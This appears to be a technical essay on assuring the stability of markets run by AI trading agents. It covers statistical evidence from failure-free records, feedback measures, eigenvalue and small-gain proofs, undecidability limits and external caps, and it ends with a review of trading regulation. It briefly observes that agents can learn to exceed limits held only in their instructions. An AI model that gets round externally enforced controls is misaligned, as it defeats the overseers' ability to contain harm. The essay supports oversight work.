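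*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with an expert who is 99% confident that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 100,000 of the occasions that call for it. The expert has not said how often the system might fail if that belief is wrong. In the worst case it would fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next occasion could be about 1%, a thousand times the figure the expert had in mind. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a less extreme example. If 90% of new airliner types have an accident on one flight in ten million and 10% have one on every hundredth flight, a passenger on a new type runs a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the 10%.

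Experience without failures gradually reduces that doubt. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The standard calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million, and one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. Both of these figures are for the worst case, in which any car that misses the hundredfold goal is only just worse than a human driver, because such cars are the hardest to tell from good ones.

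The same formula works for cascades. Take the claim "less than once a century", and let the prior belief be that the rate is a hundred times lower still, at most once in 10,000 years:

| Confidence beforehand | Quiet years needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after six quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 520 | 10.5% |
| 50% | about 300 | 51.5% |
| 90% | about 75 | 90.5% |

Six years without a cascade barely change anyone's confidence. A supervisor who is confident at the end was already confident at the start, and should ask where that confidence came from. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety monitors that engineers can verify by conventional means. A hard cap on what an agent may sell is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but the cap would have to be very convincing to justify 90% confidence.

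The method also needs a record whose days are representative and do not share a hidden cause. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined an assessor who suspects that one test's outcome may be linked to the next. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises, peaks and then falls, because a very long clean run is a reason to suspect that the tests were too easy or that nobody was detecting the failures. The exception is a system simple enough that it might contain no faults, and a market of language-model agents is hardly that simple. It is reasonable to suspect that one market day's outcome is linked to the next, because calm days come in long stretches.

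Records can also be too coarse. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that count a vehicle monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They found that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can give dangerously optimistic results. A supervisor could be misled in the same way if an exchange reported only how often its safeguards went wrong, without separating needless halts from failures to halt when needed.

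One way to make the method useful is to limit the claim to a short future period, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) did in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. If an assessor is 92% confident that a fleet of vehicles has no dangerous fault, a year without mishaps supports 95% confidence that the next five years will also be free of them, provided that the fleet stays the same size. If the fleet has grown steadily from nothing and keeps growing, the same record supports that confidence for only about the next year and a half, because a larger fleet covers the same miles sooner. A supervisor could authorise agents one stage at a time in this way. But 92% confidence that a new kind of agent has no dangerous fault is a lot to start with, and Bishop and his co-authors don't expect anyone to have it for ordinary self-driving cars.

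### Why the record of AI agents counts for less

All these calculations treat the rate as constant, at least between known changes. Butler and Finelli noted that a varying rate would need even more testing, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

The first reason to expect the rate to change is that the use of agents is growing. Suppose use has doubled every year for six years and the risk is proportional to use. The six-year record is then equivalent to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 years at today's level, or just under two. This raises the upper limit on today's rate from one cascade every two years to about 1.5 a year, and the limit will double again next year if use does. Even this assumption of proportional risk is optimistic. Doubling the number of self-driving cars roughly doubles the number of accidents, but doubling the number of agents that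 react to one another can raise a feedback gain from 0.6 to 1.2, past the threshold of 1 above which loops no longer die out by themselves. Quiet years at 0.6 would not show that the market is safe at 1.2.

Updates are the second problem. If a supplier replaced the model four months ago, the current version has only four months of record, which gives a limit of nine cascades a year. Some of the earlier record may still count, and Zhao and colleagues worked out how much. Suppose the previous version of a car had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles, while one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and the same is true of an update. They also give a rule for predicting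 from past successes. If we start from ignorance and see n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, a supplier's ten harmless updates would justify about 92% confidence that the eleventh will be harmless.

A change of surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how far an unchanged car's winter driving record can count as evidence for summer, when dangerous conditions are less common. With 90% confidence that summer was no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. Trading agents often move in the less favourable direction, from calm markets into turbulent ones, where nobody could honestly state such confidence.

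Losses are also very uneven in size, so even a record that contains cascades can leave out the most damaging ones. Suppose a loss ten times as large is about 13 times as rare (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1). The largest 1% of cascades then cause about two-thirds of all losses in the long run, but a record of twenty cascades has an 82% chance of including none of them. The average loss in such a record would be misleadingly small, and a supervisor who based capital requirements on it would set them far too low.

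### Measuring feedback before it runs away

If waiting for cascades takes centuries, it would be better to measure the feedback itself, which operates every day. The usual tool is the *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a market the events may be trades or price changes, and their expected rate at time t is

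λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate of outside events, such as reactions to news. The sum runs over all past events, and φ is how much an event at time tᵢ adds to the rate at time t. The area under φ is the *branching ratio*, n, which is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly, as *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) explains. It works like the feedback gain, but for the number of events instead of the size of price falls. The average rate is μ/(1 − n), so with ten outside events a minute and n at 0.8, there are on average fifty events a minute, forty of them triggered by earlier events.

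In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to price changes in the E-mini, the futures contract in which the flash crash began. They used windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes on every suitable trading day from 1998 to 2010. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007, and they attributed this short-term feedback mainly to trading algorithms. They proposed the measure as a step towards predicting flash crashes.

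In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disagreed about both the level and the trend of n. According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), they objected that Filimonov and Sornette had assumed an exponential φ, in which an event's influence fades quickly, whereas in real data it fades slowly, with a long tail. Using a φ that decays more slowly, they found that n had stayed very close to 1 throughout the decade.

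Short windows can produce a false trend. Suppose each price change triggers 0.95 others on average, 0.4 of them within ten minutes and the rest over hours or days. An estimate that covers only the first ten minutes will be near 0.4, with the later reactions wrongly attributed to fresh news. If faster computers then bring 0.7 of the reactions inside the ten minutes, the estimate rises to 0.7, although the total is still 0.95.

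Estimates can err in the other direction too. A simpler method, from Hardiman and Bouchaud's *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), counts the events in many long windows and compares the mean of the counts with their variance:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

When events arrive independently, the variance of the number per window equals the mean, which gives n = 0. Feedback bunches events together and raises the variance. With a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,500, n is 0.8. But variation in the flow of news can produce the same n without any feedback. Suppose a market has no feedback, and half its windows fall in busy periods that average 150 events and half in quiet periods that average 50. The mean is again 100, and the variance is 100 + 50² = 2,600, so the formula again gives 0.8.

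The dispute has continued. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024), a review, cites a later paper whose title includes the phrase "rejecting criticality", where criticality is the idea that n is almost 1. That paper lets the background rate vary over time, which removes some of the false feedback. The difference between the estimates is large in practice. One outside event leads to 3.3 events in all if n is 0.7, and to 50 if n is 0.98.

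A supervisor could not safely use either figure as an alarm. If n was close to 1 for a decade, an alarm set at 0.95 would have sounded through thousands of uneventful days. If n was nearer 0.7, its ordinary level gives little idea of how high it might go when buyers withdraw. The model also counts every price change equally, whatever its size or direction, so a busy market in which prices bounce up and down can have a high n without being near a crash.

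The measure would be more useful if records showed which agent placed each order, because the supervisor could then estimate how many of firm B's orders are triggered by each of firm A's. Suppose an order from either of two firms triggers, on average, 0.5 further orders from the same firm and 0.6 from the other. Each firm alone has a branching ratio of 0.5, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. According to *Hawkes processes in finance*, the simple formula does not extend easily to several groups, so the supervisor would need a more demanding estimation method and more data. A firm could also place small orders at random times and measure how the others respond. Because the timing is random, news cannot explain the average response, but the test shows only how the market reacts to small disturbances.

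### Near misses and alarms

An exchange with no cascades to study might count near misses instead, such as sharp falls that reversed just before a halt. Near misses are more common, so their rate is easier to estimate. Six years without one would limit near misses to at most 0.5 a year. If one in fifty near misses turned into a cascade, that would limit cascades to at most 0.01 a year, or one a century. Without near-miss data, supporting the same limit would take 300 years without a cascade.

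The estimate depends on one in fifty near misses becoming a cascade, and the exchange cannot establish that rate from its own record. Suppose there were 60 near misses in six years and none became a cascade. By the rule of three, at most 3 in 60, or 5%, of near misses become cascades. At ten near misses a year, that gives a limit of 0.5 cascades a year. The exchange would get the same limit by ignoring the near misses and counting the years without a cascade, because the number of near misses cancels out. Near misses tighten the limit only if the conversion rate comes from another source, such as a similar market that has had cascades, and only if cascades there begin in the same way.

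Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. They often report disengagements, when a human driver takes over, but Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating the trend in disengagements does not justify a safety claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini count near misses and disengagements as "leading indicators", whose relation to actual accidents is still a major concern. In trading, the count could fall because agents had become safer, or because firms had learned to split their orders so that each stayed just below the level an exchange records.

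A near miss is much better evidence of danger than the absence of near misses is of safety. It can show that a particular chain of reactions exists, and it may refute a conditional claim. Aviation authorities require airlines to report severe incidents for this reason, and accident rates have fallen during the decades of such reporting. A supervisor could require firms that run agents to report near misses in enough detail to reconstruct which agents reacted to which.

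Because cascades are rare, even an accurate early-warning measure can give many false alarms. If a cascade happens once in ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, an alarm that sounds before 90% of cascades and on 1% of ordinary days will sound falsely about 25 times for each cascade. That may be acceptable if the response disrupts little, such as asking firms to lower their agents' limits for the day, but not if the response is to close the market. The alarm must also sound early enough to act on. The steepest part of the flash crash lasted only a few minutes, so a branching ratio calculated over ten-minute windows could have confirmed the crash, but probably too late to warn of it.

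## Mathematical proofs of stability and limits on contagion

Unlike a trading record, a mathematical proof can cover conditions that have never occurred, because its conclusion holds whenever its stated assumptions do. For a single feedback loop, the assumption is that the gain stays below 1. The same reasoning extends to a real market, where many agents respond to one another to different degrees.

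### A table of responses

Make a table with a row and a column for each agent. In each cell, enter how much the row's agent sells in response to one unit of selling by the column's agent. Mathematicians call such a table a *matrix*. Suppose three agents each respond by 0.3 to each of the other two:

| | to Agent 1 | to Agent 2 | to Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of Agent 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
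| Response of Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Response of Agent 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

If Agent 1 sells 100 units for a reason unrelated to the other agents' sales, Agents 2 and 3 sell 30 each. In the next round, Agent 1 responds to those 60 units by selling 18, and Agents 2 and 3 respond to each other by selling 9 each. Total sales in each round are 100, 60, 36, 21.6 and so on, each 0.6 times the one before. They add up to 250, so the agents can amplify a shock by a factor of at most 2.5.

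If each response rises from 0.3 to 0.5, every row adds up to 1.0. The first sale of 100 then leads to another 100 in every later round, so the selling never dies out by itself and the guarantee no longer holds.

For any number of agents, write A for the matrix, s for the list of sales that outside events cause, and x for the list of total sales. Each agent's total is its outside sales plus its responses to everyone else's total, so

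x = s + Ax, which gives x = s + As + A²s + A³s + …

This sum is finite for every possible shock exactly when all the *eigenvalues* of A are smaller than 1 in size. Some patterns of selling keep their proportions from one round of responses to the next, and an eigenvalue is the factor by which each round multiplies such a pattern. In the first example, equal selling by all three agents is such a pattern, and its eigenvalue is 0.6.

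A single large response does not necessarily make a market unstable. Suppose one agent sells 2 units for every unit another sells, and the other sells 0.1 units for every unit the first sells. A sale then shrinks to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 of its size each time it goes round the loop. This is a simple case of the *small-gain theorem*, which engineers use to show that connected machines will remain stable. The theorem guarantees that two systems in a loop are stable together if each is stable by itself and the product of their gains (here 2 and 0.1) is below 1.

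*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extended the theorem to any number of systems and to responses that are not proportional to their causes. Each cell of the matrix then holds a curve instead of a number. Roughly, the theorem requires that, at every set of activity levels other than complete calm, at least one system's response to the others would be smaller than its own assumed level. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) shows that when responses are proportional, this is the same as requiring the matrix's largest eigenvalue to be below 1.

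The curves matter in finance because responses can strengthen or weaken during a sell-off. They strengthen when falling prices lead lenders to force sales, and they weaken as selling grows in Kohli's simulated market.

### A limit for each firm

A matrix for 100 agents has 9,900 responses to estimate, and no firm knows more than its own row. But the row totals alone can be enough to show that a cascade will die out. Suppose each agent's responses to the others add up to at most c, and let M be the largest initial sale by any agent. Then no agent responds by selling more than c × M in the next round, or c² × M in the one after. If c is below 1, the responses shrink toward zero, and no agent's total sales exceed M/(1 − c).

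A supervisor can therefore check each firm separately against the same limit and draw a conclusion about the whole market. Tests of individual programs usually don't support such a conclusion, as the flash crash showed. It holds here because the limit restricts how each agent reacts to anything the others might do, so the tester doesn't have to guess what they will do.

*Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016) applies the same reasoning to banks. Its matrix records what each bank has lent to the others relative to its own capital. The largest eigenvalue lies between the lowest and highest of the individual banks' totals, so limiting every bank's total also limits the eigenvalue. Limiting only the average does not work, and the paper describes networks that become unstable while the average stays the same. For example, if two agents each respond to the other by a factor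 of 1.1, their responses will keep growing, even if a third agent with a total of 0.2 brings the average down to 0.8.

A market can be stable in this sense and still suffer a large cascade. Suppose 100 agents each sell 0.6 units for every unit that one well-known trader sells, and ignore everyone else. Every row total is within the limit and there is no loop, but if the trader sells 100 units, the followers sell 6,000. To prevent this, the limit can apply to each agent's response to the average sale of all the other agents. In the example, that average is 1 unit, so each follower may sell 0.6 units in response, or 60 in total. Under this limit, total selling is at most 1/(1 − c) times the total shock.

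The limit's effect also depends on whether it is tied to the price or to other agents' sales. A firm may promise that its agent will sell at most 10 units for each 1% fall in the price. If buyers withdraw and each sale starts to move the price twice as far, the agent can sell twice as much in response to the same sales by others without breaking the firm's promise. A limit tied to other agents' sales avoids this problem, though it can't control how far the price falls when the agents sell.

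The supervisor also has to keep a margin below 1. If new firms can join indefinitely and their totals are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, each total is below 1, but no single c below 1 covers them all. *A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for infinite networks* (2019) cites examples in which conditions that are sufficient for finite networks fail when the number of systems is unlimited. Setting the same fixed limit for every firm, such as 0.6, avoids this problem.

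### What delays change

Agents act on information of different ages, but if c is below 1, this only slows the process down. *Fault Tolerance of Accelerated Asynchronous Fixed-Point Iterations on Flexible Computing Infrastructure* (2026) restates a theorem by Frommer and Szyld about processes in which each round shrinks differences by at least a fixed factor. Such a process reaches the same end point even if the participants use outdated information, as long as there is a limit on how old that information can be.

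Delays are dangerous when stability depends on buyers offsetting sellers. Suppose that after each fall, trend followers sell enough to cause a further fall 0.9 times as large, while bargain hunters buy enough to cancel 0.6 of it. If both act at once, the net gain is a harmless 0.3. If the bargain hunters are d rounds late, the price change in the next round is

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ − 0.6xₜ₋d

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, worked out when equations of this form are stable, for a group of language-model agents that spread false claims while other agents correct them after a delay. By these formulas, the largest safe correction in the trading example is 1 when the delay is one round, about 0.65 for two rounds and about 0.49 for three. The bargain hunters' correction of 0.6 is therefore safe at a delay of two rounds but not at three, because their late purchases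 then push up a price that has already recovered, and the swings grow.

It is less clear whether real language-model agents follow the equation. In Itkin's exploratory tests, in which a program outside the models calculated the corrections, five of six models showed larger swings with a longer delay. A larger study with 400 factual questions was inconclusive about whether a longer delay made the swings larger or smaller.

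A supervisor who doesn't know the delays can still obtain a guarantee by adding up the sizes of purchases and sales instead of letting them offset each other. According to *On Unbounded Delays in Asynchronous Parallel Fixed-Point Algorithms* (2016), a linear process with arbitrary delays converges in general only if the largest eigenvalue of its matrix is below 1 after every negative entry is made positive. The trend followers and bargain hunters fail this test because the sizes of their responses, 0.9 and 0.6, add up to 1.5. Responses of 0.5 and 0.4 would pass whatever the delay. The test is strict because it ignores the benefit of stabilising purchases, but those are also the trades that tend to arrive late or disappear in a panic.

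### Defaults that spread through debts

Economists have proved similar limits for banks that owe one another money. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, asked what each bank can pay when its income depends on what the others pay. A bank with enough money pays in full, and a bank without enough divides what it has among its creditors. They proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, that under mild conditions there is only one, and that a computer can find it efficiently. One method is to assume that every bank pays in full, calculate which banks cannot, reduce their payments, and repeat. Payments never rise and cannot go below zero, so they settle.

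Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, give an example with one large bank and four small ones. The large bank has assets of 150. It owes 100 to households and companies and 10 to each small bank, so its net worth is 10. Each small bank has a net worth of 5. If the large bank loses 80, it has 70 left to pay debts of 140, so every creditor gets half. Each small bank then loses 5 and only just survives, but any larger loss at the large bank would bring down all four.

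They then derived a bound that needs only each bank's own figures. The large bank can lose at most its 150 of assets, of which its own net worth absorbs 10. Its creditors bear the other 140, and the banks' share of that is 40/140, or 40. Contagion therefore cannot bring down the four small banks if their combined net worth is above 40, however they are linked. In general, contagion from bank i to a group of banks is impossible if

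combined net worth of the group > βᵢ × (cᵢ − wᵢ)

where βᵢ is the share of bank i's debts that it owes to other banks, cᵢ is the value of its assets outside the banking network, and wᵢ is its net worth.

Glasserman and Young applied this to the 50 largest banks in European stress-test data from 2011. On average, the right-hand side was 3.2 times a bank's net worth, so a typical bank could not topple, through unpaid debts alone, a group whose combined net worth was more than 3.2 times its own. They also bounded how much the links between banks add to losses. The highest β among these banks was 0.43, so each euro of unpaid debt could grow to at most 1/(1 − 0.43), about 1.75 euros. If no bank had more than a 1% chance of direct default, the links would raise expected losses by at most 1.75%, or 4.2% with heavy bankruptcy costs.

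These small numbers cover only losses that spread through unpaid debts. Glasserman and Young emphasise that fire sales, a general tightening of credit and a loss of confidence in borrowers can do much more damage. They cite an estimate that about two-thirds of banks' losses from weakened borrowers and trading partners in 2007–09 came from falling valuations, and only a third from defaults. Trading agents would spread losses mainly through prices, which the bound leaves out.

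### When more links make things worse

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) studies how the pattern of debts among banks affects how many of them fail. In its model, each bank owes the others the same total amount and normally has the same amount of money to spare after paying its outside creditors. One bank then suffers a loss. The critical size of that loss is the total spare money of all the banks.

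Suppose ten banks have 5 to spare each, so that the critical loss is 50, and that they owe one another enough to pass large losses on. The number of banks that fail is:

| Pattern of debts | Loss of 48 | Loss of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, in which each bank owes only the next | 9 | 10 |
| Every bank owes every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

With a loss of 48, the first bank absorbs 5 and passes on 43. If it owes money to all nine others, each loses about 4.8 and survives. In a ring, the next bank takes the whole 43, absorbs 5 and passes on 38, and so on until the tenth bank can absorb what is left. With a loss of 52, the system cannot absorb the full amount, and dense links spread the shortage to every bank. Separate groups do better because the loss cannot reach the other half of the system, and outside creditors of the failed banks bear the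 rest.

A supervisor who tested the fully linked system with losses of up to 48 would have found it the safest of the three. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the pattern of links would not matter in this way if the banks' responses were proportional. For example, a ring of agents that each respond by 0.6 to one neighbour has the same largest eigenvalue as three agents that each respond by 0.3 to both others. Here the responses are not proportional, because a bank passes on nothing until its spare money runs out and then passes on everything.

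The two papers give different impressions of how dangerous links between banks are, and much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the order of payment. Glasserman and Young assume that outside creditors share losses equally with other banks, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues assume that outside creditors are paid first. If the large bank in the earlier example had to pay the 100 it owes households and companies first, a loss of just over 30 would bring down the four small banks, compared with just over 80 under equal sharing. Both theorems are correct, so a supervisor has to find out which order of payment the law requires.

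### What no general procedure can decide

All these proofs assume that each agent's responses are known, but no method of analysing code can establish them for every program. By *Rice's theorem*, proved in 1953, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. For any program P, one can write a trading agent that first runs P and then, if P finishes, sells everything it owns. The agent is dangerous exactly when P finishes. A perfect detector of dangerous agents could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*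 (2026) gives the general proof along these lines.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that anyone can confirm that a program breaks a rule such as "never sell everything" by running it until it does, but no procedure can clear every safe program. One of his examples searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. It passed every test of up to a million steps, but this does not settle whether it is safe.

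Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% of them were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test missed none. These results are only mildly reassuring about trading agents, because those agents are far from random and may run for years before they meet the conditions that make them sell.

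Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one can check them exhaustively. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it receives no new inputs, it must repeat a state within that many steps, and from then on it does nothing new. A computer can quickly check the roughly one billion states of a 30-bit machine, but checking those of a 100-bit machine at a billion states a second would take about 40 trillion years. Ten agents with only 1,000 possible states each have about as many joint states as the 100-bit machine. Pérez-Acle also proved that no method avoids this problem in general, since a checker that is always right must take nearly as long on some programs as running them would.

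### Proofs for restricted designs

Rice's theorem rules out a method that accepts any program and always judges correctly whether it is safe. It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program, or every program of a restricted kind, is safe, and a supervisor can turn away programs that are hard to check. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) tells teachers that the theorem means the guarantees of code review and of checks on AI behaviour "can never be total", but this is true only of a method that must accept any program and always give the right verdict.

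Pérez-Acle makes this precise. A gatekeeper can work without sorting all programs correctly, as long as it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Several systems already work this way. The Linux operating system lets outsiders add small programs to its core only if an automatic checker can prove them safe. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, stops each transaction when it uses up its computing budget. With *proof-carrying code*, a program's author supplies a proof of its safety, and the recipient's computer only has to check the proof.

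The gatekeeper also rejects safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this by examining every possible machine of a few very small sizes. The simplest rule, which rejects any design containing the forbidden action, admitted 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five. Such a crude rule would probably exclude almost every useful trading agent, since trading agents need to be able to sell.

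Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem. They conclude that developers should build guarantees into a system's architecture, including a guarantee that it stops, instead of trying to prove them afterwards for an arbitrary model. In trading, for example, the language model could be as complicated as its owner likes, as long as all its orders pass through a small separate program that refuses any order above a limit. It would then be enough to prove that the small program enforces the limit, without predicting what the model will do, and such a program can be simple enough to check completely.

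### Agents with no fixed response

A proof about a matrix applies to a market only if the matrix describes the agents correctly and the proof covers the danger that concerns the supervisor. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested this on language-model agents that passed information to one another. A chain of agents should have been the most stable arrangement, judging by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, but it had the largest errors in the experiment, about twice those of the other two arrangements. The eigenvalue describes whether an initial disturbance grows, whereas most of the errors came from small random deviations that each agent added.

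Even the threshold of 1 depends on how the modeller fills in the table. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which describes how preferences spread among language-model agents, sets each agent's influence on itself, the diagonal of the table, to 1. The largest eigenvalue then can't be below 1, and only the excess over 1 measures the agents' effect on one another. A supervisor can therefore learn little from a firm's reported eigenvalue of 1.05 without knowing what values are on the diagonal of the firm's table.

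Learning agents raise a more basic problem, because their responses change. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, studied a simple learning rule under which agents gradually shift towards actions that have done better than average. They proved that, in suitably designed games, agents using this rule can imitate any computer program. So even when the learning rule is fully known, no general procedure can decide whether such agents will ever reach a given state, such as a stable outcome. The games are artificial and the proof assumes continuous learning, so the result doesn't show that ordinary markets are unpredictable.

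The eigenvalue test can also fail when agents change how they respond to each other. Suppose that in odd minutes Agent 1 sells two units for every unit Agent 2 has just sold, while Agent 2 ignores Agent 1. In even minutes they swap roles. If either arrangement lasted, the selling would stop after one response, and every eigenvalue of its matrix is 0. A supervisor who measured the matrix each minute would therefore find the market stable every time, even though the selling doubles every minute when the two arrangements alternate.

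The limit on row totals works even if every agent changes its behaviour between rounds. If no agent can respond with more than c times the largest recent sale, where c is less than 1, the largest response shrinks every round. The limit has to be enforced from outside the agent, because an agent that can learn a new response can also learn to exceed a limit that exists only in its instructions or habits.

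A limit enforced from outside an agent can't depend on why the agent is selling, so it has to cover all the agent's sales. Suppose each agent may sell up to b units a minute for any reason, plus c times the average that the other agents sold in the previous minute, where c is less than 1. If m is the most any agent sold in one minute, then the most any agent can sell in the next is b + c × m. Once m is at or below b/(1 − c), it stays at or below that level. With b at 10 units and c at 0.6, the level is 25 units a minute, so if every agent starts within it, no agent ever sells more than 25 units a minute and ten agents together never sell more than 250. This holds whether the agents follow fixed rules, learn from experience or use a language model, and whether or not they share a supplier.

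Such a proof supports a conditional claim about the speed of selling. It doesn't show how far prices will fall, which depends on the buyers, or how much the agents will sell in total. Ten agents selling at the maximum rate could still sell 15,000 units in an hour. If that would be too much, each agent also needs a limit on its total sales.

The proof also assumes that the limit applies to every agent. If nine of the ten agents are limited to 0.6, the tenth can still bring the market back to the point where selling no longer dies out by itself, but only by selling seven units for every unit the others sell on average. A small firm without a limit is therefore tolerable, but a single very large one can undo the guarantee. An agent that reaches its limit in shares can also weaken the guarantee by continuing to sell in futures, since arbitrage carries the fall from one market to the other.

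## Evidence that a cascade would be stopped

Caps on what each agent may sell limit how fast selling can grow, but prices can still fall a long way if buyers are scarce. A supervisor may therefore also want to know how much a cascade would cost before somebody stopped it. For years, financial firms have had to prepare for emergency stops, and the rules already require them to test some of the systems involved.

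### What firms must already show

In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 governs investment firms that trade by algorithm. Britain carried the rules over when it left the EU. Before a firm uses a new algorithm, or substantially changes an old one, it must test that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm runs these tests away from the live market, then introduces the algorithm within preset limits on, for example, the number of shares it trades and the size of its orders.

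During trading, the firm's systems must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and cap the number of messages sent to an exchange. Staff who monitor trading must receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a *kill function*, which cancels all its unexecuted orders at once, on one exchange or on all of them. The function does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that has bought £50 million of shares by mistake still owns them.

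Every year the firm assesses itself against these rules and runs a stress test, in which its systems must handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. After a calm six months, this may be an easy test. A firm whose busiest day brought 10 million messages must show it can handle 20 million, but a panic might bring 50 million. The test also checks only whether the firm's computers can keep up with the traffic, not how its algorithms' reactions would affect other firms.

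The main American equivalent is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. A broker with direct access to an exchange must run automatic checks on every order before sending it. The checks must reject orders that appear to be mistakes and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

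Knight Capital, a large broker, was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update made Knight's order router send millions of orders while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. In the 45 or so minutes before Knight stopped it, the firm bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where these positions built up, but had not connected the limit to any automatic control. The written limit would have looked fine in a self-assessment, but a test that tried to exceed it would have shown within minutes that it was not enforced automatically.

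Both sets of rules require checks on each firm separately. They would catch another failure like Knight Capital's more reliably than a repeat of the flash crash, in which most of the programs did what their owners had designed them to do.

### Guidance written for AI

Most of the recent supervisory guidance on AI is also about the individual firm. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's market regulators, published a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), a summary on a legal blog, says the toolkit is non-binding and covers every type of AI system, including agents. The toolkit suggests questions a supervisor could ask a firm about its governance, outside suppliers, disclosures and records, and lists indicators for tracking how widely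 firms use AI. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), a reprint of the press release, adds that IOSCO will now review what firms do in several of these areas.

In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, consulted on 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. Business Quarter reports that they cover subjects including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Good records and a rehearsed response to incidents would help a firm stop a faulty agent sooner. They would help less if every agent was working properly and the problem was how the agents reacted to one another.

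The Dutch markets supervisor, the AFM, warns in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that firms' models can amplify one another in ways that no participant can foresee or control, even when each firm follows sound practices. The AFM wants AI systems to remain controllable at all times. It raises for debate whether authorities need more powers to act when interactions between models disrupt a market, but doesn't say what those powers should be. It also raises the question of whether today's market infrastructure still suits increasingly autonomous models.

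*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts uses of AI agents by who can control them. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can stop them all. If several organisations share a platform, each can stop only its own agents, and any further control depends on the rules they have agreed. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. An individual organisation has less control in each successive case, and the report advises organisations to recognise where their control ends.

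A cascade is easier to contain on a shared platform, such as a stock exchange, because its operator can pause everyone. Agents that pay bills, move savings or buy goods from online shops work in a setting closer to the open internet, which has no such operator.

### A bound on the loss

A containment claim needs a figure. The simplest way to get one is

maximum loss = exposure rate × (time to detect + time to stop) + positions that cannot be unwound

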